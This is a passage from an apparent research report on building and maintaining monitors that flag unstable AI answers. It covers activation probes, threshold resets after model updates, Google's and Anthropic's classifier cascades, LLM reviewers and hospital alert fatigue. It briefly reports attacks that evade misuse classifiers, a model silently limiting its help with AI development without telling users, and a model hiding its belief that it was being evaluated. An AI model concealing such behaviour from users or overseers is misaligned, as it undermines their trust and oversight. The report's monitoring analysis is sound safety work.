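The AUROC is 0.983 in every row because none of the changes affects the order of the prompts. The last two rows come close to what happened in the two Mistral updates.

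Shire and Kim checked whether a shift and a change in spread are enough to explain the real results. They took each harmless prompt's old score x and calculated what it would become if only the average μ and the standard deviation σ had changed:

new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

The formula reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests, compared with 73% for the shift alone. Many of those tests were easy because the rate had barely moved. In the 22 tests where it had moved, the formula was that accurate in 77%, and the shift alone in 41%. The formula needs the scores from after the update, so it explains the change but cannot forecast it.

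#### Resetting the threshold

If the monitor still ranks prompts in the same order after a model update, the developer only needs to set a new threshold. Shire and Kim kept 1,000 harmless prompts, ran them through the updated model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. In the nine tests of this method, the false positive rate returned on average to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method needs no new labels because the update doesn't change which prompts are harmless.

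A reset does not always restore the old detection rate. In the worst case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble those the original threshold was meant for. Unlabelled live traffic is a risky substitute, because the mix of prompts can change. Shire and Kim tried a reset that kept the threshold at the same percentile of live-traffic scores. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the new threshold was far too strict, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of them.

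An instability alarm would need one more step because, unlike the harmfulness of a prompt, the stability of an answer depends on the model. For example, the old model may always have given the same answer about two cold remedies, while the new one gives different answers. Before reusing a set of "stable" questions, the developer would have to repeat and reword each one with the new model, and challenge its answers, to see which are still stable. This requires computing power but no experts.

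#### When the probe itself goes stale

Some updates also damage the ranking, which a new threshold can't fix. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and requests that call for a refusal. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, did so in 43% to 54%. In about one in seven fine-tuning tests, the AUROC ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

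Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of the personal information probe but in only 8% of tests of the refusal probe. Even when the AUROC falls slightly, a monitor can miss many more cases. The AUROC of the high-stakes probe typically fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The information usually survives fine-tuning in a different form. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Realignment takes less work than retraining. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits a formula that converts the new activations into the old format so the old probe can read them. This repaired all 111 stale probes in the test, with repair defined as recovering at least half the lost AUROC or exceeding an AUROC of 0.70.

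That standard does not cover the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of realignment. The false positive rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind and in 13 of 27 with the other. A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure the false positive rate and usually has to reset the threshold.

Fine-tuning harmed the AUROC much more in Duan's tests than in Shire and Kim's, and it is unclear why. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training. The content of the training seemed to matter in both. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B briefly on general instructions, the false positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target at the worst layer. After the same amount of training on safety data, it was 21 times its target. Training meant to make an assistant's answers steadier might disturb an instability probe in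 a similar way, but neither study tested this.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transfer probes from one model to another. They describe each input by how close its activations are to those of a few hundred fixed examples, and a probe can transfer because every model processes the same examples. When predicting early in a solution whether a mathematics answer would be right, transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.818 for probes trained on the model itself. But on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe scored 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79. Transferred probes also lost more performance at a fixed 10% false positive rate than their AUROC suggests, so they need the same checks as any other probe.

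### Rounding errors that change a verdict

A monitor may raise an alarm on one run and not on the next, even with the same model, question and threshold. Servers process several users' messages together in a batch to save time, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how this affects probes that classify film reviews and spam, using three models, several batch sizes and three number formats.

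When the probes read the activations at the end of the user's message, 0.076% of verdicts changed between two runs. When they read the activations at the twentieth token of the reply, 2.8% changed, mostly because the reply itself had changed. Where the recorded tokens matched, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where they differed.

The replies differed even though Khatri had switched off random variation. In bfloat16, a common low-precision format, a new batch size changed the first token of 2.1% of replies, and by the twentieth token 25% of replies differed. With more precise 32-bit numbers, batch size changed no recorded tokens and no verdicts.

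Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the twentieth token because roughly as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Two users who ask the same question could get different warnings while the developer's accuracy figures stay the same. An instability alarm that reads the activations just before the reply would largely avoid this problem. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive than these probes, because the monitors have to work at low false positive rates on harder cases.

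### Maintenance after each model release

An instability alarm would need a routine check whenever the developer changes the model's weights. Quantisation alone seems less risky, but it still calls for a smaller check. Before releasing an updated model, the developer should:

1. Take a stored sample of recent conversations from many different users, including enough on high-risk subjects such as medicines.
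2. Repeat, reword and challenge the questions with the new model, and label each answer as stable or unstable.
3. Run the existing probe on the same hardware and in the same number format as the live service, and count false alarms per conversation and by subject.
4. Reset the threshold if the false alarm rate has moved, then measure how many unstable answers the alarm still catches.
5. Realign or retrain the probe if it catches too few, and set the threshold again.
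6. Confirm the result on conversations that played no part in the earlier steps.

The test takes a modest amount of computing. With one original answer, ten repeats or rewordings and one challenge per question, 1,000 questions require 12,000 replies. If 5% of the answers are unstable, this yields about 950 stable cases, more than three times the 299 that a 1% limit requires, but only about 50 unstable ones. If the alarm caught 30 of those 50, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. To narrow that range, the developer would need several thousand questions, or extra ones that earlier versions of the model answered inconsistently. The developer should use the extra questions only to measure detection, because the threshold has to come from ordinary traffic.

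The false alarm rate can also drift between releases as users raise new subjects, so the developer should periodically repeat the count on recent conversations. If there are too few stable conversations to support the chosen limit, the alarm should stay off until the developer has collected more.

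## How developers monitor deployed language models

Google has put activation probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has tested them on live traffic to Claude. An instability alarm could therefore use methods that large developers already have. Their published monitors are designed to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but the monitors' compute requirements, false alarms and procedures for handling flags are still a useful guide.

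### How misuse differs from instability

Some people try to evade misuse monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that testers spent 1,736 hours trying to get past one of Anthropic's monitors. By contrast, a user who asks about two cold medicines has no reason to hide the question from an alarm for unstable answers.

Instability is also easier to label than harm. Deciding whether a request about hacking is harmful requires judging what the user could do with the answer, and Google had security experts label its examples. A developer can check whether an answer is unstable just by asking the model the same question again, and can do this for real conversations as well as test questions.

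Unstable answers are probably far more common than attacks. A misuse monitor can flag one request in a thousand and still catch most attacks, but an instability alarm that flagged so few turns would miss nearly all unstable answers. The alarm should therefore trigger a response that is practical to use often. Refusing to answer, the usual response to misuse, would make little sense for a question about cold medicines.

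### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google drew on their findings for the probes it deployed. The results below come from test sets, some of which include samples of real traffic.

Probes add little computation because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. A separate language model used as a monitor would have to process every conversation again, which could double the computation needed for an answer if it were as capable as the model it monitored. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two methods for Gemma 3, a family of open models. A linear probe that uses activations from every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running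 the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate monitor needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Long inputs caused the most trouble. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on inputs that were mostly computer code, with a short request somewhere in the text. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results depended on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

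| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Attacks missed in long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 0% | 87.9% |
| Highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 44.0% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

A probe that averages its scores over the whole input misses a short harmful request inside a lot of harmless code, because the code's low scores pull down the average. A probe that uses the highest token score raises more false alarms on longer inputs, because each extra token is another chance of one. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless input of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time.

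The paper's text partly contradicts these results. According to the text, attention probes, which use the weighted average in the second row, raise too many false alarms on long inputs. The attention probe in the table raised none and missed most of the attacks. The false alarms came from probes that used the highest scores. Five versions that used the highest-scoring tokens had false alarm rates from 1.9% to 82%, so how the developer trains such a probe also matters.

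Kramár and colleagues chose the probe in the last row for further tests. It averages over ten tokens at a time to smooth out isolated spikes, then takes the highest average so that a short attack still stands out.

Long replies could cause the same problem for an instability alarm. The score S that Chen, Cheng and colleagues calculate from next-word probabilities is the highest value in the reply, so a long reply will tend to score higher than a short one even if its conclusion is just as stable. Averaging over ten tokens might not help, because the near tie between "safe" and "unsafe" in the cold-remedy example lasts for only one token. A probe that reads the activations once, just before the reply, avoids this problem, though it may still behave differently after a long conversation.

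### What Google's threshold implies about costs

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

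This does not mean that Google considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack. The weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, the average cost per request is:

(1 − π) × C_false × false alarm rate + π × C_miss × miss rate

A weight ratio of 10 to 1 fits this formula if:

C_miss / C_false = (1 − π) / (10 × π)

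Under Google's weights, a missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one request in 1,000 is an attack. If the same weights were used for unstable answers, and 5% of turns were unstable, a missed unstable answer would be only 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio might suit travel questions but would be far too low for dosing advice. A developer who reused the weights for an instability alarm would therefore set the threshold too high for questions where a missed reversal could injure someone.

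### Google's cascade

A cascade uses the probe to decide which cases need a closer look. Google's version treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. It sends anything in between to a language model instructed to look for attacks.

The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it sent 8% of cases to Flash. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap for most of the settings that Kramár and colleagues compared. The saving is clearer, as they estimate that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

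Combining the selected probe with a language model, Flash, probably helps because they fail on different cases. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known tricks for getting past safety training, while Flash missed 8.7%. When another model had hidden the attack in a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Sending more cases to Flash eventually made the cascade worse, because Flash overruled the probe on cases the probe had classified correctly.

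For an instability alarm, the second stage could ask the same question repeatedly, as suggested earlier. An 8% limit would allow this check on 80 of the 1,000 hypothetical turns, enough for the 40 flagged by the strict alarm but not the 140 flagged by the sensitive one. With the strict alarm, the system would catch 30 of the 50 unstable turns instead of 45, unless it used the spare capacity to check the turns with the next-highest scores.

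### Anthropic's classifiers for Claude

Anthropic's system is also a cascade, but its second stage doesn't replace the probe's score. A linear probe reads Claude's activations throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by further training of its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

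final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It was a shadow deployment, in which a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The classifier therefore cleared all but about one in 110 of the cases it received. The probe can have a low threshold because most of its false alarms only use some extra computing.

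The 0.05% is a refusal rate, not a false positive rate, because some of the refused queries may have been harmful. False alarms therefore affected at most 0.05% of all queries. The precision cannot be calculated without knowing how many of the flagged queries were harmful.

Anthropic's earlier figure was higher. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Comparing 0.38% with 0.05% exaggerates the improvement, because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts queries. Cunningham and colleagues also compared four systems by the share of live queries refused:

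| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate classifiers for questions and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the question | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this measure, the probe mainly reduced the amount of computing needed. The system that used it refused slightly more queries than the two systems above it in the table, but fewer than the earlier system.

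A flag rate of 0.05% would be too low for an instability alarm. If 5% of turns are unstable, an alarm that flags 0.05% of turns can catch at most one in a hundred of the unstable ones, even if every flag is correct. Anthropic's first-stage rate of 5.5% is a better guide, because it shows that a large developer can run a second check on that share of its traffic.

### What happens after a flag

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags something, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system notifies the user of the switch. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had set the classifiers cautiously, so they would sometimes flag harmless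 requests.

This rate is measured per session rather than per query and covers many more subjects, so it is not comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. If close to 5% of sessions included a switch and sessions averaged ten queries, at least 0.5% of queries would have triggered one, ten times the Sonnet 4.5 rate. Anthropic could tolerate more false alarms partly because the user still got an answer.

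The average also doesn't show how much rates differ between uses. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw widely varying rates of switching to the older model, including 100% on a test called ProgramBench. Even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. The developer of an instability alarm should therefore publish rates by subject as well as an average.

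Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that narrowing the biology classifier in August reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own tests, with some of the largest improvements for everyday health questions. A reduction that large suggests that many of the earlier alarms were unnecessary, although the figure counts all alarms, not just false ones. New safeguards can also add false alarms. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, it had a new classifier that could produce more of them.

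Switching models could also work for unstable answers. Anthropic gives a risky request to a less capable model because that model can do less damage, but a question about two medicines that gets an unstable answer should go to a more capable model, or to one that can look up the labels. A false alarm would then cost the developer money instead of giving the user a worse answer.

Anthropic wrote in the system card, its report on Fable 5, that Claude would detect requests about developing frontier language models and limit its own effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make this safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) noted in June. Silently rechecking an answer is easier to defend because it is meant to improve the answer, but developers should still disclose the practice, especially if a different model may write the final reply.

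### Monitors that put activations into words

A probe gives only a score, which doesn't explain why the probe fired. Anthropic is also developing tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

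In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed someone was evaluating it but did not say so. However, the training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly require a description to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with other methods.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants more monitors that read activations because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Some of Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a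 primary line of defence.

The same caution applies to an instability alarm, but here the developer can check a description more easily. If it suggests that Claude was undecided about the two medicines, the developer can test this by asking the question again. There is no equally simple test of whether Claude believed that someone was evaluating it. A description could also help the developer fix the problem, for instance by showing whether the model was undecided about the ingredients or about the safe dose.

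### Language models as second-stage reviewers

A developer could also ask another language model to review each flagged answer. The reviewer might see the first model's reasoning as well as its answer, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how that affects its verdict. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion, and the customer reviews shown to the models always included evidence of the violation.

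The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation. Each model judged every recommendation with no account, with a short summary, and with more detailed walkthroughs that described every criterion as checked. These accounts came from templates, so they did not record any model's real reasoning. The table combines the five reviewers' results for cases where the evidence did not name the restaurant it described.

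| Account shown to the reviewer | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 39% |
| Detailed | 0% | 60% |

The detailed account made the reviewers more suspicious but hardly better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. When right and wrong recommendations are equally common, the account is worth showing only if a missed error is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm (21 / 1.4).

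An instability alarm would send the reviewer a different mix of right and wrong answers. The sensitive alarm's 140 flags include about 26 wrong answers and 114 right ones. At the rates in the table, a reviewer would reject 44 of the right answers without the detailed account and 68 with it. The account would help the reviewer catch only about 0.4 more wrong answers, so it would be worth using only if missing an error did about 65 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. These figures are only a rough guide, because an error in a flagged medical answer may be much harder to spot than an expensive restaurant.

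The choice of reviewer also matters. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most elaborate one. If a recommendation broke a criterion, that account falsely claimed the criterion had been double-checked. Between the same two conditions, Claude Opus 4.6's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 22% to 30% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 26% to 37%, but these increases could be due to chance.

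Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant's name reduced false alarms in all five reviewers. With the most elaborate account, Qwen's false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 65%. Without labels, about 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant the evidence described. For the cold remedy, the system should therefore label each ingredient list with the product's name and probably leave out the first model's account of its own checks.

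The reviewer's confidence can help identify wrong verdicts, but only for some models. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Claude Opus 4.6 was 13.7 points less confident in its wrong rejections, so a developer could send its low-confidence verdicts for another check.

Models that review answers can also be unstable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues ran each review three times, and MiniMax M2.5 changed its verdict at least once in 16.8% of cases, compared with about 1% for the two Claude models. A developer who uses a model to review unstable answers should first measure how often that model changes its own verdicts.

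### Measuring an instability alarm on live traffic

None of these publications from Google and Anthropic reports results for an instability alarm or for a mark that warns users about a doubtful answer. The closest feature they describe is Fable 5's notice, which shows users which model answered but not whether the answer would change. Anthropic's figures measure how often these notices appear, but not how users respond to them, which would need to be tested in experiments with people.

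A developer could fill part of this gap with a shadow deployment like Anthropic's. The alarm would run on live traffic without showing its flags, and the developer would later repeat, reword and challenge a random sample of the questions. The sample has to include turns the alarm did not flag, or the developer could measure precision but not sensitivity.

The sensitive alarm leaves 860 of the 1,000 invented turns unflagged, and only five of those are unstable, so the unflagged sample would need to be large. A sample of 10,000 unflagged turns would contain about 58 unstable ones. Together with 1,000 flagged turns, that would be enough to estimate the alarm's sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points. At eleven extra replies per turn, the test would take 121,000 replies, which is a small job for a company with millions of users.

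The developer would also need permission to keep the conversations long enough to test them. Anthropic already keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and its other models of that class for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, and says it won't use the data for purposes unrelated to safety. Testing for unstable medical answers would arguably count as a safety purpose, but Anthropic would have to tell its users so.

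## Observational studies of alerts in hospitals and clinics

For more than twenty years, hospitals have recorded how people respond to computer warnings. Clinicians dismiss most of the warnings, and reviewers who later check the patients' records often agree with those decisions.

### How the alerts work

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software compares the order with the patient's record and with a database of rules about doses, interactions, allergies and duplicate drugs. If a rule matches, an alert appears. If the alert is interruptive, the doctor has to cancel the order, change it or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list.

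Drug allergy alert rules are deliberately broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes a hospital in Alabama where an alert fires if the new drug is on the patient's allergy list, belongs to the same class as a listed drug or falls in a related group. Codeine therefore triggers an alert for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes basic systems like this from more complex ones, which also check allergy tests and whether the patient has already tolerated the drug.

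Patient-deterioration software repeatedly calculates a risk score from the patient's record, without needing an order to trigger it, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems. It is designed to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, and it updates its score every 15 minutes.

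An instability alarm would work like the sepsis alert, but users would see it just when they are deciding what to do, as doctors see prescribing alerts.

### Where the 49% to 96% comes from

Papers on alarm fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. That range comes from a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*. The review covered 17 papers, only nine of which gave numbers.

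Each end of the range describes one type of alert, not a hospital's average. The 49% comes from a five-year study at a Boston teaching hospital and covers only alerts where the drug definitely matched a recorded allergy. The rate for those alerts rose to 73% over the five years. The 96% is for medium-severity interaction alerts in a 2003 study of primary care in Boston. Doctors in that study overrode 89% of high-severity interaction alerts and 85% of low-severity ones, so the override rate did not fall steadily as severity rose.

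The range also leaves out lower figures in the same review. At one hospital, doctors overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses. In Canadian primary care, the override rate for interaction alerts was 35%, although van der Sijs and colleagues suspect the rate was low because the study counted some interactions in a separate category.

Override rates have stayed high since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

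### When an override is right

An override can be the right decision even when the alert is correct. The drug's benefit to the patient may outweigh the risk, or the doctor may plan to monitor the patient. Accepting an alert can also be a mistake if it leads the doctor to cancel a drug the patient needs. Reviewers have to examine the patients' records to find out which overrides were right.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, most of which included such reviews. The table gives the lowest and highest results the paper lists for individual studies. Some of these ranges differ from those in the abstract, which does not always match the paper's data.

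| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged right |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Older patients | 14% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to override allergy alerts, as one would expect when a morphine allergy triggers a warning about codeine. They were right much less often when they overrode alerts about kidney function, which can require a different dose of a drug the patient has taken safely for years.

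The range for interactions is wide partly because the studies examined different overrides. The 0% comes from a study of cases in which intensive care staff had dismissed the warning as inaccurate. Two other studies, by overlapping teams, covered outpatient alerts from the same three years and reported 12% and 68%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) reported the higher figure, based on eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often. Many of the wrong overrides in that sample put patients at risk of very low blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

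It is also easy to confuse whether an alert was valid with whether overriding it was wrong. Poly and colleagues report that 63.5% of overrides in the 2003 primary care study were appropriate. But van der Sijs and colleagues report that reviewers in that study agreed with 95.6% of the decisions to override a valid alert. They also report that 36.5% of alerts were false in one of two studies, apparently this one. Since 36.5% and 63.5% add up to 100%, Poly and colleagues' figure is probably the share of alerts that were valid, and nearly all the overrides were right.

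Inappropriate overrides can still do serious harm. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study with 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Harm was rarer in the older studies, most of them outside intensive care. Van der Sijs and colleagues report that adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overrides in three studies. In the two that also assessed preventability, preventable events followed at most 0.8% of overrides.

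#### A high score for ignoring everything

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 382 passive alerts, which appeared as text beside the order, in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. They judged the appropriateness of each alert separately from that of the physician’s response.

| | Right response | Wrong response | Unclear |
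|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Physicians responded appropriately to 92% of the alerts, but ignoring every alert would have been appropriate about as often, because 93% of them were irrelevant. Physicians wrongly ignored 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered and changed eight orders that they should have left alone.

The sample exaggerates how often alerts are irrelevant, because Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that physicians frequently overrode and left out interaction alerts. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a response was right. Still, the same problem would affect an instability alarm. If 95% of answers are stable, a user who never checks will usually be right not to check, so a developer should separately measure how users respond to unstable answers.

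Park and colleagues also found that the software's logs were misleading. The logs listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but patients' records showed that physicians gave the drug anyway in at least 155 of those 182 cases, often by deleting the order and entering it again within 48 hours. An assistant's logs could be misleading too. A user who closes a warning may still heed it by checking the box of cold medicine, and a user who clicks "show sources" may not read them.

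### Overload and desensitisation

Clinicians may override alerts because they have considered them and judged them to be bad, so a high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. Evidence of fatigue would be that clinicians respond less often over time to alerts that are no less useful than before. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for such a decline. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which they stop noticing a particular alert after seeing it many times, even if they have plenty of time.

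Overload and desensitisation call for different remedies. A hospital could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, while desensitisation might require changing how an alert looks or retiring it after a few months. Légat and colleagues quote a definition of alert fatigue that assumes desensitisation.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York City. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

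To test for overload, the study compared clinicians who received different numbers of alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

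A 30% drop is large enough for extra reminders to be counterproductive. If it is causal and applies at every level, the number of reminders a clinician accepts per visit is proportional to:

n × 0.7ⁿ

Here n is the number of reminders per visit. The result is 0.70 for one reminder, 1.03 for three and 0.71 for six, so a clinician who receives six would act on about as many as a clinician who receives only one, and fewer than one who receives three. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2.

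To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

The data therefore favour overload, especially from uninformative alerts. The case against desensitisation is weaker, because it depends on six reminders shown to clinicians who already received thousands a year and may have stopped paying attention long before. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In their own data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload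 explanation either. The researchers suspect that these clinicians' patients differed in some unmeasured way.

Repeating a drug alert that clinicians had already overridden almost never changed their decision. They overrode 99.9% of these repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the earlier alert. They may have kept overriding an alert because they remembered their earlier reasoning or because they were no longer reading the alert.

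Users may instead respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, which psychologists call probability matching. They would then heed 32% of flags from the sensitive alarm described earlier and 76% from the strict one. In 1,000 turns, they would heed flags on about 8 wrong answers with the sensitive alarm and 12 with the strict one, so the sensitive alarm would lose its advantage.

### The Epic sepsis model

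Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of the Epic model before outside researchers had properly tested it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%).

At a threshold score of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18%. Of these alerts, 843 correctly identified sepsis, a precision of 12%. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

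The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, wrongly describes this as "63% effective" at detecting sepsis early. An AUROC is not a detection rate, and the model missed two thirds of cases.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be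 useful to patients. In later tests of the first version, results varied widely by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems. The researchers set the model's threshold in each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

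| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

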